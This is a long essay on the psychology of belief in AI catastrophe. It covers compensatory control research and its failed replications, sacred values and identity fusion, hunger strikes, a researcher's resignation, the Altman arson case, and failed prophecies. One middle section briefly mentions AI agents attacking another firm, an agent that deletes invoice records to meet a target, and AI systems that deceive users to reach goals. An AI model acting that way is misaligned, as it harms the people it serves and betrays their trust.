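People can find order without attributing it to a person or a god. *Lacking Control Increases Illusory Pattern Perception* (Whitson and Galinsky, 2008) reports six experiments on whether people who lack control see patterns that aren't there. In one, people did a task with random feedback, so their answers didn't affect whether they were told they were right. They then looked at grainy pictures, half of which contained no image. On average, they saw something in 5.2 of the 12 empty pictures, compared with 3.5 for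 people who had received no feedback.

Another experiment separated lack of control from fear. Everyone described a threatening event, but some had been in control of it and others hadn't. Those who hadn't saw more images in random dots and thought it more likely that a conspiracy had caused ambiguous events at work. A third experiment used a fictional stock market. Two companies had equal proportions of good and bad news, but the second had half as much news overall. When the researchers described the market as volatile, people overestimated how much bad news there was about the second company, and 25% chose to invest in it, compared with 58% when the market was stable. In the final experiment, people who had recalled a lack of control no longer saw extra patterns if they first spent time thinking about a value important to them.

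Whitson and Galinsky admit their samples were small, but argue that the results are convincing because they are so consistent. That consistency is a little suspicious. A p-value is the chance of finding a difference at least as large as the observed one if lack of control has no effect. In the ten main comparisons, the p-values range from 0.02 to 0.09. If the effect were real and each experiment had an 80% chance of detecting it, more than half of the p-values should be below 0.01. P-values that mostly fall just under the usual threshold of 0.05 are more typical of research in which unsuccessful experiments go unpublished.

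### What happened when others tried

*Compensatory control and the appeal of a structured world* (Landau, Kay and Whitson, 2015) reviewed 55 studies and found a correlation of about 0.25 between reduced control and seeking structure. Van Elk and Lodder reanalysed these studies in *Experimental manipulations of control do not increase illusory pattern perception* (2018) and found strong evidence of publication bias. Correcting for it lowered the correlation to 0.19. They also ran seven experiments on magical thinking, conspiracy beliefs, paranormal beliefs and agent detection, which is the tendency to sense that some being is present or responsible. Reducing participants' control did not increase any of these. The two experiments on agent detection are the most relevant to AI, because compensatory control theory has to explain why people would see a mind behind a disaster.

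Hoogeveen, Wagenmakers and colleagues, including Kay, repeated Kay's experiment on belief in God in *Compensatory control and religious beliefs* (2019). The original had nine people per group, which gave it only about a 12% chance of detecting an effect of the corrected size. The new study had 829 people. On a seven-point scale, Dutch people who recalled an uncontrollable event believed in a controlling God slightly less than the others did (2.55 against 2.76), while Americans who recalled one believed slightly more (3.37 against 3.20). The Dutch data were about 5 times as likely if the memory task had no effect as if it had one, and the American data about 11 times as likely.

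Defenders of the theory can reply that in the failed replication, people who recalled events they hadn't controlled still felt as in control of their lives as everyone else. One American recalled a neighbour quietly paying for dinner, which isn't threatening. *Lacking Control* (2011), a pair of experiments, found that people who lacked control saw more illusory patterns when the situation was bad, but fewer when it was good. This would explain the failure, but Kay's original experiment also used pleasant memories, so by the same reasoning it shouldn't have worked either.

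The reply works less well against the findings in *Does Perceived Lack of Control Lead to Conspiracy Theory Beliefs?* (Stojanov, Bering and Halberstadt, 2020). In its first study, with 272 people, those who recalled an uncontrollable event felt less in control than a neutral group (2.64 against 2.96 on a four-point scale). But their belief in conspiracies was slightly lower than the neutral group's, a difference that could easily be chance. Asking people about control might have restored their sense of it, so a later study left those questions out, and it still found no effect. *Does lack of control lead to conspiracy beliefs?* (Stojanov and Halberstadt, 2020) combined published and unpublished experiments and found an average effect of almost zero. Studies were more likely to find the predicted effect when they asked about specific conspiracy theories than when they asked about conspiracies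 in general.

Better evidence for the theory comes from outside the laboratory. *Perceived Lack of Control and Conspiracy Theory Beliefs* (Stojanov, Bering and Halberstadt, 2022) reports that tornado victims came to believe more in conspiracies about the weather, and that changes in their sense of control predicted changes in these beliefs. A tornado causes a much more serious loss of control than a psychologist's writing task can.

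*Does Lower Psychological Need Satisfaction Foster Conspiracy Belief?* (Albath, Greifeneder and colleagues, 2024) used four annual surveys of 55,269 New Zealanders. When people's sense of control fell below their own usual level, their belief in conspiracies tended to be slightly higher a year later, as the theory predicts. But when their belief in conspiracies rose, they tended to feel less in control a year later, so the belief didn't restore their sense of control.

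People in the New Zealand surveys also reported whether their lives had a clear purpose. Those who generally felt that their lives lacked meaning believed in conspiracies more. But when someone's sense of meaning rose above its usual level, their conspiracy belief tended to rise afterwards, which is the opposite of what we would expect if people believed in order to make up for a lack of meaning. A rise in belief also didn't predict more meaning a year later. Conspiracy belief here means agreeing that official accounts of major events often hide the truth, which is very different from believing in AI catastrophe. Still, these results are a reason not to assume that people adopt frightening beliefs because they lack purpose, or that such beliefs give them purpose.

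### A villain or a slow decline

If the theory is right about AI, people who feel powerless should find a scheming machine more believable than a catastrophe caused by accidents, competition between companies or a gradual loss of human influence. But a superintelligence is an odd enemy to find comforting. Sullivan's students thought about personal rivals and political opponents they could hope to beat, whereas someone with a p(doom) of 95% expects the machine to win. Stojanov and colleagues similarly object, in the case of conspiracies, that evil plotters are a poor source of order when people could turn to kinder and more respectable sources.

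For AI, those alternatives include trusting the government to regulate it or expecting a benevolent superintelligence to run the world well. Such a superintelligence is much closer to Kay's controlling God than a hostile machine is. Compensatory control could therefore make people optimistic about AI as easily as afraid of it. Judging by Sullivan's results, fear should be most common among people who feel powerless and also think society is falling apart.

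Many writers on AI risk don't offer a villain. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, contrasts older accounts, in which AI systems rapidly seize control, with newer ones, in which humanity gradually loses it. The best-known of the newer accounts is "Gradual Disempowerment" (2025), by Kulveit and colleagues. In their account, AI replaces people at work and in economic decisions, and AI-generated content transforms culture. States come to rely on AI administrators and depend less on democratic participation. Institutions slowly stop serving human interests, until people can no longer reverse the process. Nobody has to plot this decline, because it follows from what Kulveit and colleagues call "the natural evolution of current trends and incentives".

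In a similar account by Kasirzadeh (2025), manipulation, security threats, surveillance, economic disruption and violations of rights gradually weaken society until it collapses. If people believed in AI catastrophe mainly because they needed an enemy, researchers who take it seriously would be unlikely to develop accounts like these. They could still have other motives, such as wanting to be the first to notice a danger.

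However, a story can be orderly without a villain. Later versions of compensatory control theory also include abstract kinds of structure, such as a theory of evolution that makes it look predictable instead of random. Jedlička criticises the gradual accounts for being too tidy in much this way. They include feedback that makes the risks worse but none that holds them back, and society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, whereas in real history people organise, resist and change direction. If Jedlička is right, gradual disempowerment might also appeal to someone who can't bear chance. But if the theory predicts belief in both the scheming machine and the slow decline, it can't explain why anyone prefers one to the other.

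### When the machine does have a goal

A simpler explanation for why people describe AI as an agent is that some AI systems behave like one. Developers train them to complete tasks, then give them an objective and tools and let them choose their own steps. We can predict a chess program's moves by assuming that it is trying to win, without assuming that it would be disappointed to lose. In 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked another AI firm, and describing the attack as a random malfunction would leave out most of what happened.

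The usual argument for AI doom depends on whether engineers can control what a powerful system pursues. A system can have a goal without being hostile, and the argument doesn't require hostility. How helpless people feel has no bearing on whether engineers can control such a system.

Describing software as an agent can still be a mistake. If a program at Ines's old company charged a customer twice, she would look for a bug, and it would be silly to say the program wanted the money. But suppose the company told an AI agent to reduce the number of unpaid invoices, and it deleted their records. It would be reasonable to say the agent was trying to meet its target, and anyone who called the deletion a bug would be worse at predicting what the agent might do next.

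Researchers could adapt Whitson and Galinsky's picture task to test whether feeling powerless makes people better at detecting scheming or just more likely to suspect it. They could show people 24 reports of AI failures, 12 in which a system had deceived its users to reach a goal and 12 ordinary malfunctions that looked similar. Suppose people who feel in control suspect scheming in 8 of the deceptions and 3 of the malfunctions. People who feel powerless would be more prone to false suspicion if they suspected it in 8 deceptions and 6 malfunctions, but better at detecting it if they suspected it in 10 deceptions and 3 malfunctions. The original experiments couldn't make this comparison because almost everyone spotted the real images.

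By Hoogeveen and colleagues' calculations, such a study would need about 185 people in each group. It would also need a better way of lowering their sense of control than asking about a pleasant memory. A survey finding that people who feel helpless have a higher p(doom) would not be enough, because anyone who expects machines to take control of the future has a good reason to feel that she has little control over her own.

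## When does belief in a cause turn into sacrifice?

Most people who think AI might kill everyone do very little about it. Most of the researchers who put the risk at 10% or more in the AI Impacts survey presumably went back to their ordinary work. A few people have gone hungry or given up a lot of money for the cause, and prosecutors say that one man tried to kill for it. Kruglanski's theory traces such commitment to a need to matter. The devoted-actor model, which the anthropologist Scott Atran developed with several psychologists, instead emphasises values and group bonds. In this model, people make extreme sacrifices to protect a sacred value when they also feel at one with the group that holds it.

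### Values people won't sell

A sacred value is one that its holder refuses to trade for money or other material gain. It can be religious, or secular like democracy. Most parents would refuse to sell a child for $10,000, and raising the offer to a million would only disgust them more.

Gómez and colleagues (2017), in *The devoted actor's will to fight*, measure sacredness by asking whether people would give up a value in return for benefits to themselves or their community. They count the value as sacred only if people refuse to consider any such trade. Other signs they list include resisting social pressure, ignoring ways out of a conflict, and caring as much about a distant goal as a near one.

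People can think about such values in terms of duty or results. *The price of your soul*, a brain-imaging study, describes the first way of thinking as absolute and independent of outcomes, and the second as weighing costs and benefits. *What Sustains Wars*, a review of research on the will to fight, quotes a 2009 interview that Atran and a colleague conducted with Ramadan Shallah, the leader of Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Shallah called fighting a sacred duty and said, "Don't ask me what the political solution is to be." Someone weighing costs and benefits would need at least a rough idea of the solution.

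The best-known experiment on sacred values, which Atran, Jeremy Ginges and two colleagues published in 2007, tested how people respond when offered money to compromise on them. The researchers showed hypothetical peace deals to Jewish settlers, Palestinian refugees and Palestinian students. Each deal required people to give up something many of them held sacred, such as land or the refugees' right to return. Some saw only this deal, some saw it with money added, and others saw it with the other side also giving up something sacred. Among people who held the issue sacred, the money increased support for violent opposition to the deal, while the other side's symbolic sacrifice reduced it.

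A higher offer makes an ordinary sale more attractive, but offering money for a sacred value is insulting because it implies that the value has a price and asks the holder to sell it. A sacrifice by the other side isn't insulting in this way, because it acknowledges that both sides are giving up something money can't replace. For the same reason, *What Sustains Wars* warns that programmes that try to buy off extremists could backfire. An AI company that offered a campaigner a huge salary might likewise strengthen her opposition. But people also get angry about bribes when no sacred value is involved. She might simply conclude that a company willing to pay so much to silence her has something to hide.

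Atran and his colleagues also looked for the difference in the brain. *Neuroimaging 'will to fight' for sacred values* studied supporters of Lashkar-et-Taiba, a militant group allied with al-Qaeda, while they decided how far they would fight and die for various values. A region involved in deliberate control was less active when the value was sacred. This fits the idea that the supporters weren't weighing costs and benefits, but the region might also have been less active because the choice was easy. I find the evidence from the peace deals more convincing, since calculation alone doesn't explain why extra money would make a deal worse.

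### Feeling one with a group

Identity fusion is a felt oneness between the self and a group, person or cause. To measure it, researchers show people pictures of a small circle labelled "me" and a larger one for the group, with different amounts of overlap. Only people who choose the picture of complete overlap count as fused. Researchers also use verbal scales, on which people rate how far they agree with statements such as "I am one with my country".

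A football supporter who is fused with his club keeps a strong sense of himself as an individual and feels that he and the club make each other strong, whereas a supporter who is only loyal may put the club first and think of himself as one fan among thousands. *Shared dysphoric experiences activate identity fusion, but not forever* describes fusion as including a sense of personal responsibility for the group or cause, which is close to Harry's heroic responsibility. Researchers first applied the idea to groups but have since extended it to values and abstractions, including humanity and climate action. Someone worried about AI could therefore be fused with an organisation, a circle of friends or humanity itself.

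The psychologist William Swann and his colleagues tested fusion with versions of the trolley dilemma. They asked Spaniards whether they would jump to their deaths in front of a runaway trolley to save other members of their group. People fused with Spain were much more willing to jump than people who weren't. *Engaging in extreme activism in support of others' political struggles* summarises later work that also links fusion to joining revolutionary battalions and resistance movements. This is stronger evidence, because joining a battalion is a dangerous act rather than an answer to a hypothetical question. However, fighting alongside other people may also cause fusion.

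*Why True Believers Make the Ultimate Sacrifice* compared fusion with sacred values and moral convictions in six online surveys. Each was associated with approval of fighting and dying for a cause, but fusion was the strongest predictor when the researchers considered all three together. The researchers caution that this may be because their questionnaire for fusion was better than those for the other two.

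Fusion is also very common. *The Radicalization of Brexit Activists* found that over 70% of the demonstrators it studied, who were campaigning for or against Brexit, were fused with their group, compared with 41% of people in Swann's original study. Those who had campaigned for longer were more willing, hypothetically, to die or use violence, but hardly anyone did either over Brexit. If one in 100,000 campaigners would turn violent, and fusion made this ten times as likely, 9,999 of every 10,000 fused campaigners would still be peaceful.

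### Fighters in Iraq

Most of these studies ask comfortable people what they would do in an emergency, but Gómez and colleagues went to the front line in northern Iraq in early 2016 and interviewed 56 men who had fought Islamic State at the village of Kudilah. The group included 19 Peshmerga (fighters for the Kurdish regional government), 17 Kurds in the Iraqi army and 20 Sunni Arab militiamen. The researchers had hoped to interview 20 from each force, but some of the men were wounded or killed first.

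They asked each fighter whether he would do five things for his sacred values: die, let his family suffer, kill civilians, carry out a suicide attack, and torture women and children. The Peshmerga were willing to do an average of 2.6 of the five, the army Kurds 1.8 and the militiamen 1.7. More than half of the 56 had battle wounds, and the wounded men were willing to do more. The researchers treat this as a sign that stated willingness matches real sacrifice. It may be, but being wounded depends partly on chance, and a wound suffered for a cause could itself make a man more committed to it.

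All of the fighters met the definition of a devoted actor, so the study can't show whether devoted actors fight harder than other soldiers, only how they differ from one another. Each man saw a circle representing himself on a screen, between one for his group and one for his value, and had to choose between them by dragging his circle to one of the two. About 59% chose at least one value over their families, and these men were willing to make more sacrifices for their values than the others were.

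In 14 online studies with 6,649 people in Spain, more than 77% of participants in the equivalent test chose their families over the value. Those who chose the value were again more willing to sacrifice for it, but the choice accounted for only about 4% of the differences between people in that willingness. Part of this small effect comes from overlap between the questions. The Spanish list of sacrifices included letting one's children suffer physical punishment, and the Iraqi list included letting one's family suffer. Someone who has just put a value above his family will naturally score higher on those items.

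Ines faced a milder version of this choice when her colleagues urged her to resign with them in protest. If she was fused with the organisation, that would help explain why she stayed. In the AI world, a strong bond with a group can prevent a sacrifice as easily as cause one, because many sacrifices consist of leaving the group.

### Hunger strikes

In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices in San Francisco. He said the race to build more powerful AI was putting everyone's lives at risk, including those of the people we love, and demanded that the company stop. A few days later Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet began a hunger strike outside Google DeepMind in London. Trazzi asked the company to promise to stop developing frontier AI models (the most capable ones) if the other leading companies agreed to do the same. He later ended his strike for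 health reasons. Neither company did what the protesters asked.

Going without food for days is a real sacrifice, and the strikers may well have regarded human survival as something nobody should trade for profit. But Trazzi's demand was very unlike Shallah's answer, because it named a political solution and accepted that one company acting alone would achieve little. A hunger strike is also an old tactic. It puts pressure on a company only if people believe the striker won't give up easily, so even a protester who had calculated every step would try to look as determined as possible.

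### Leaving before the equity vested

The researcher Jacob Coxon gave up money when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He had been there for four months, and told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that employees must stay for six before their equity vests, or becomes theirs to keep. He still owns equity in OpenAI, where he had worked before. Mills notes that other AI researchers have resigned over safety, but after years of work and presumably after their stock had vested.

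Coxon joined Anthropic because of its reputation for safety, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, which relays a Wall Street Journal account. He found its efforts sincere, but came to believe that no company could safely build AI that surpasses people without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. He said he did not want to join the industry's rush to build AI that improves itself. In his resignation post, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* published in Turkish, he was optimistic about agreements between American laboratories to control the pace. He thought that warnings such as the attack on Hugging Face had made such agreements more feasible, and he urged other researchers to use the moment to demand different conditions.

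Much of this sounds like calculation. He chose an employer for its likely effect on safety, changed his mind after working there, and tried to influence his colleagues when he thought they might listen. Calculation explains the timing less well, since he could have waited two months and kept the equity. Perhaps he could not bear to contribute any longer, which would be closer to duty. But leaving early also made him more believable. He told Mills, "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation", which would have been harder to say with vested shares.

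Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, publicly backed Coxon and said the company had no plan yet. The two agreed about the danger, but only Coxon left over it. Hubinger may think he can reduce the risk more from inside, so his decision to stay, like Ines's, doesn't imply a lower p(doom).

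### The attack on Altman's home

On 10 April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco and set fire to an outside gate. Less than an hour later, police say, Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down. Nobody was hurt. AP's *Attorney for suspect in attack at Sam Altman's home* (2026) reports that prosecutors charged him in state court with attempted arson and two counts of attempted murder, which carry sentences from 19 years to life. He also faces federal charges over explosives and an unregistered firearm. He pleaded not guilty to the state charges in May, according to Newsday (2026).

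Court filings describe writings in which he called AI a danger to humanity and warned of "impending extinction". He wrote that if he was going to urge others to kill, he had to "lead by example" and show that he was sincere. Taken at face value, these words describe someone prepared to lose his freedom for a cause, but they don't show that he had calmly worked out how attacking one executive would save anybody.

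His lawyer, Diamond Ward, gives a different explanation. She says he was suffering from acute psychosis at the time and is now receiving treatment, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). His parents told AP that his mental health problems had begun recently. Courthouse News quotes Ward as saying that he first saw a psychiatrist in February, two months before the attack. The prosecutor complained that the defence had blacked out most of a doctor's report. He had not been convicted of anything by 8 July, when the judge scheduled the preliminary hearing for 19 August.

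The devoted-actor model needs a group that holds the value, and it is hard to identify one in this case. FOX LA's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* reports that Moreno-Gama had been active two years earlier on an online forum of PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI. PauseAI and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that warns about the dangers of AI, both condemned the violence, so the attack was a very bad way to earn their respect, if he wanted it. He may also have had help. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that in June police were looking for a young woman who had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout.

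Some researchers would still ask whether he was fused with a cause. *Extreme overvalued beliefs and identities* argues that threat assessments of lone attackers focus on individual vulnerabilities and almost entirely neglect fusion. That may be a gap, but if a man with no supportive group can be fused with humanity as a whole, the model can explain nearly any attacker who claims to be saving the world, including one who is psychotic.

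### Devotion or calculation?

People who think everyone may die have an obvious practical reason to make sacrifices. Suppose an engineer would lose $1 million in equity by resigning from an AI company. If she stayed and gave the money to a charity that saves a life for every $5,000, she would save 200 lives. With eight billion people alive, resigning would save more than that in expectation if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than one in 40 million. She thinks it would lower the chance by one in a million, saving 8,000 lives in expectation, so she resigns. If she is deciding by the number of lives saved, she should stay for $100 million, because donating that would save 20,000. If she is acting on a sacred value, she should refuse both amounts and might find the larger one more insulting.

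The usual test for a sacred value, offering money, stops working if she also counts future people. With 100 trillion descendants at stake, the same one-in-a-million reduction is worth 100 million lives, and the company would have to offer her more than $500 billion to change her mind. She would refuse every realistic offer, just as somebody with a sacred value would, although she had only calculated the expected number of lives saved. A psychologist who used this test on effective altruists could easily mistake such a calculation for a sacred value.

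A better test would be to offer the engineer more of what she wants. Suppose she learns that she could reduce the risk twice as much by returning to the company to work on safety. She should return if she is calculating, but refuse if she believes that building such systems is simply wrong, even though refusing leaves everyone in more danger. Researchers could also tell her that her resignation had no effect on anybody. She should then regret resigning if she did it for the results, but not if she did it out of duty. If new evidence halved her estimate of the risk, she should be willing to give up less for the cause only if she had been calculating.

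Calculation and devotion can be hard to separate in practice, because people may begin by calculating and then stop. *Why does Existential Threat Promote Intergroup Violence?*, a study of young Israeli Jews, found that when existential issues were at stake, support for violence had more to do with justice and meaning than with whether violence would improve anything. The paper warns that people may support violence in such conflicts even when it is unlikely to succeed. The participants were thinking about the Palestinians and Iran, human enemies with a history, so the result may not apply to software. Still, if fear of extinction makes people care less about what works, belief in AI catastrophe can produce devotion even in people who had no earlier need for a heroic role.

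Reporters also hear mainly about public sacrifices. A researcher who turned down a job at an AI company and told only her husband would be better evidence of duty than any of these cases, because she would gain neither influence nor admiration. But no journalist would write about her. Three hunger strikers, one researcher who resigned and one man awaiting trial are too few, and too unusual, to show what motivates the thousands of people who worry about AI. Even these five cases range from a conditional request to DeepMind to writings that the defence says came from a man in a psychotic crisis.

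## What happens to believers when the end does not come?

People who have given up a job, money or friends for a belief have a strong reason not to find out that it was false. If believing in a catastrophe also gives them a purpose, they lose that too when it does not happen, so we might expect them to cling to the belief. Groups that set a date for the end of the world are useful to study because the date eventually arrives. The most famous study of such a group is *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. People have cited it for decades as proof that a failed prophecy makes believers more fervent, but its account of what happened is now in serious doubt.

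### The flood of December 1954

Dorothy Martin, a housewife in Oak Park, near Chicago, believed that beings from other planets guided her hand as she wrote. In 1954, she said, they told her that a great flood would devastate North America on 21 December and that flying saucers would collect her followers the day before. Her most important followers were Charles Laughead, a doctor at Michigan State University's health centre, and his wife Lillian. Festinger's team learned of the prediction from a newspaper and joined the group with several paid observers, all posing as believers.

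According to the book, the group made a brief effort to publicise the prophecy in late summer, then lost interest in recruits and turned most reporters away. On 20 December followers gathered at Martin's house, removed all the metal from their clothes and practised a password for boarding a flying saucer, "I left my hat at home". No saucer came, and early the next morning Martin wrote what became known as the Christmas message, which said the group had spread so much light that humanity had won a reprieve. Her followers now called the newspapers themselves and announced that they would sing carols on Christmas Eve and hope to be picked up then.

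The three psychologists had predicted something like this. They expected belief and recruiting to grow after a failed prophecy if five conditions held:

1. The believer is deeply convinced, and the belief affects how she acts.
2. She has done something for it that is hard to undo.
3. The belief is specific enough for events to refute it.
4. Events do refute it, and she recognises this.
5. She has the support of other believers.

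Festinger called the discomfort of holding two clashing thoughts, such as "I lost my job over the flood" and "there was no flood", cognitive dissonance. The believer can't change the first or deny the second, so she looks for an explanation that makes the sacrifice worthwhile. Each new convert makes her explanation seem more likely.

Laughead fitted the theory well. He had lost his job for promoting the prophecy, and that night he told Riecken that he had given up just about everything and burned every bridge. "I can't afford to doubt," he said. This is a clear statement of motivated reasoning, although his motive may have been fear of having ruined his life for nothing rather than a wish to be important.

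### What the archive contains

Thomas Kelly, an independent scholar trained in political science, read the team's notes in a newly unsealed box of Festinger's papers. In *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (2025), he concludes that every major claim in the book is false and that its authors knew it.

His case that the group recruited long before the date rests on documents, some of them public in 1956. The book says that none of the fifty or more people who received Laughead's August letter about the flood published it, but the UFO magazine *Roundhouse* printed it in September, along with plans for a book of Martin's teachings, and a second letter in October. In April and May, Martin's messages from space had told her to look for followers and to "spread the news". According to the team's notes, Martin felt that the police were persecuting her because of her work with high-school students.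 The notes also describe Laughead telling five teenage boys who visited that only 144,000 people would be saved, which he called "pretty select", so he was offering them importance as well as safety.

Other evidence is less clear. Riecken's note that publicity had led to "a great deal of proselytizing" dates from 18 December, after the saucers had failed to arrive when first expected. By the book's own theory, that disappointment might already have made people keener to recruit. Kelly objects that the book moves the starting point to suit its evidence. When a salesman of cemetery plots called in early December, Martin and a friend spent over an hour explaining the prophecy to him, and the book treats this as part of a period of little recruiting. An air force sergeant who came on the 18th got an hour and a half, which the book presents as a sign of new zeal. Nobody measured how much time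 the group spent recruiting before and after the failure, so we can't tell whether it rose. But the group was much less secretive beforehand than the book's argument requires.

Riecken also influenced the group he was studying. At a meeting in November, the group sat meditating until he arrived. Martin introduced him as "Brother Henry" and asked whether he had a message for them. She later told him that he was God's favourite son. He wrote in his notes that he could have taken over the movement if he had brought it any message. Another observer, Liz Williams, invented a dream in which a shining man rescued her from a flood, and faked automatic writing for one of the followers. Martin took the arrival of such people as independent confirmation of her teachings. The research team made up about a third of the membership, according to The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*.

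On the night itself, Martin first produced a message that didn't satisfy people. Riecken mocked it and left the house, and Laughead followed him. Outside, Riecken said he had doubts and asked for help, which prompted Laughead's speech about not being able to afford to doubt. Riecken then went back in and announced that his doubts had gone. Festinger noted that Martin "brightened up fantastically" and started writing. She then revealed the Christmas message.

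The team's own notes record this order of events, but Kelly is inferring that Riecken drove Martin to write the message. The inference is reasonable, given how highly Martin thought of him, but she had already tried one explanation that night without his encouragement and might have found another. Either way, the study can't show how believers cope with failure by themselves, because a researcher was helping them.

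Kelly's claim that Martin recanted depends more on interpretation. In 1955 she told another UFO magazine, the *Saucerian*, that she "really didn't expect to be picked up physically", and Laughead suggested that their spirits might have been lifted. She later told an Arizona newspaper that nobody could know the hour of a cataclysm. She went on teaching for decades under the name Sister Thedra, and the twenty-four volumes of her teachings compiled by her followers contain no defence of the prophecy or the Christmas message. So she did abandon the prediction. But she had led her followers into the back garden to meet a spaceship, which shows that she did expect a physical pickup. Her later denial is closer to rewriting the past than to admitting a mistake.

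The historian Aaron Gulyas told The Debrief that Kelly should have paid more attention to how Martin's and the Laugheads' commitment to UFOs deepened after the prophecy failed. All three went on to study alien messages in Latin America, and the Laugheads waited for another saucer in May 1955. Kelly answers that they had held such beliefs before the prophecy, and that a different medium predicted the May landing. He adds that the book's discussion of Christian sects whose prophecies failed doesn't assume that their members would give up Christianity. Kelly is probably right about what the book set out to prove. But Gulyas's observation that Martin kept her vocation after the prophecy failed is just as important for the purpose hypothesis.

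According to both accounts, the group soon broke up. The book attributes this to legal trouble, since people were threatening to have Martin committed to a mental hospital and the Laugheads were fighting to keep custody of their children. Kelly attributes it to the failed prophecy, and the documents don't show which mattered more. Even readers without access to the archive had grounds for suspicion. A post in Discover Magazine notes that there is little evidence that most followers believed for more than a few days. The book also counts only eight heavily committed people among the 33 who attended meetings in Michigan, whereas Festinger wrote a year later that the whole group of 25 to 30 had "believed completely".

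The accusation of deliberate deceit is the hardest to prove. The notes show that the researchers left out a great deal, including their own influence on the group, but none of them admits in the passages Kelly quotes that the findings were false. Kelly himself says there is no record of whether they still believed their theory.

In QOSHE's *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* (2026), a copy of a Psychology Today column, the psychologists Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones defend the theory by saying that it never predicted that beliefs would always intensify after a failure, or that the effect would last forever. This is a fair defence of the theory, but it doesn't support the book's claim that Martin and the Laugheads came through with their faith "firm, unshaken and lasting".

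### Other groups that set a date

Festinger and his colleagues also pointed to the Millerites. William Miller, a farmer and Baptist preacher from New York State, calculated from the Bible that Christ would return between March 1843 and March 1844. When that period ended, his followers settled on 22 October 1844, and many of them worked harder than ever to warn people, which is what the theory predicts. When that day also passed, most of them gave up. A minority decided that the date had been right but that the event had happened in heaven. The Seventh-day Adventist Church grew out of this minority and now has more than 20 million members.

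In 1962 Jane Hardyck and Marcia Braden published a study of a Pentecostal group that had spent 42 days in underground shelters waiting for a nuclear disaster. The group seemed to meet the five conditions, but its members didn't start recruiting afterwards. Kelly says their conviction didn't endure either. However, Dawson (1999), in *When Prophecy Fails and Faith Persists*, lists the group as having survived quite well. Part of the disagreement about failed prophecy comes from treating recruiting, conviction and the survival of the group as a single outcome.

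Robert Balch and his colleagues followed a small Baha'i sect for many years. *Fifteen Years of Failed Prophecy* (Balch, Domitrovich and colleagues, 1997) reports that the sect's members entered fallout shelters on 29 April 1980, expecting a third of the world's population to die within an hour. Balch's first study, from 1983, found that the failed prophecy left the sect smaller, less convinced and less enthusiastic. Yet the sect still had members and new prophecies well over a decade later.

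Jehovah's Witnesses have expected the end several times and still preach door to door. According to Kelly's summary of the research, however, Zygmunt (1970) found that they recruited less after failed predictions, and Singelenberg (1989) found that the failure of a prophecy for 1975 harmed recruiting by Dutch Witnesses. Chryssides (2010), in *How Prophecy Succeeds*, argues that the Watch Tower Society, which directs the Witnesses, doesn't share Festinger's idea of prophecy as a prediction that can fail. The Society has changed its calculations about the last days several times, and a Witness who sees a date as a calculation can accept that it was wrong and keep her faith in the Bible.

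### Do most groups survive?

J. Gordon Melton, a historian of new religions, wrote in 1985 that times of testing "tend to strengthen, not destroy, religious groups". He thought outsiders pay too much attention to the prediction and too little to the rest of what members believe and do together. Dawson reviewed later research and agreed that many groups survive, but he warned against relying on Martin's group and thought Festinger had overemphasized recruiting. Kelly (2023), in *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal*, argues that the most common outcome is that the group ends, and that survivorship bias has misled researchers.

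Survivorship bias is the error of drawing conclusions from the cases that lasted because the others are harder to find. Suppose 100 groups predict the end of the world, and 70 collapse when it doesn't come. Ten years later a scholar looks for groups to study. She finds 27 of the 30 survivors, because they have addresses, newsletters and members who will talk to her, but only 7 of the 70 that collapsed. Of the 34 groups in her study, 27 survived, so she reports a survival rate of 79% when the true rate is 30%.

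A researcher could avoid selecting groups by their outcome if she chose them before their predicted dates arrived, as Festinger's team did. She would still need to know how many similar groups fail without any prophecy. UFO clubs in the 1950s often closed within months because of quarrels and personality clashes. If 70 of 100 such clubs collapsed after a failed prophecy, but 60 would have closed anyway, the failed prophecy explains only about 10 of the collapses.

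Kelly also checked the cases behind the optimistic reviews. Of the five groups that Melton lists as survivors, two disintegrated immediately, one lost a large share of its members, and the fate of another cannot be verified. Dawson counted a Canadian group, the Institute of Applied Metaphysics, as a survivor, although his own source said it was defunct. These errors are serious, but Kelly and Dawson disagree less about Martin's group than Kelly implies, since Dawson's table has it surviving only for a time.

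According to Kelly, some groups do better because they base their prophecies on an authority many people already accept, such as the Bible, instead of on one person's revelations. This fits the cases above. When Miller's date failed, his followers could conclude that he had misread the Book of Daniel. Martin's followers relied on her messages alone, so they had little reason to stay if those messages were wrong.

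### Evaporative cooling

A group can also seem to grow more fervent when nobody in it has changed their mind. In a 2007 blog post, "Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs", Yudkowsky compared this to cooling a gas by letting its most energetic atoms escape, which lowers the average energy of the rest. He argued that after a failed prophecy, the sceptical members leave and the fanatics remain. If four members of a group rate their conviction at 9 out of 10 and six rate theirs at 4, the average is 6. Once the six leave, the average is 9. The remaining members may then become more extreme themselves, because nobody is left to argue for moderation.

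Yudkowsky took his example of a fanatical core that outlasts the doubters from *When Prophecy Fails*. The book does describe doubters leaving Martin's group, including a young woman who went out for a drink with her boyfriend and never returned. But the more committed members soon dispersed too, so the group is a poor example. Even so, losing doubters does raise a group's average level of belief, and this applies to groups that worry about AI. If an organisation's moderate members drifted away, its average p(doom) in a survey could double even though no individual's estimate had risen.

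### Cognitive dissonance in the laboratory

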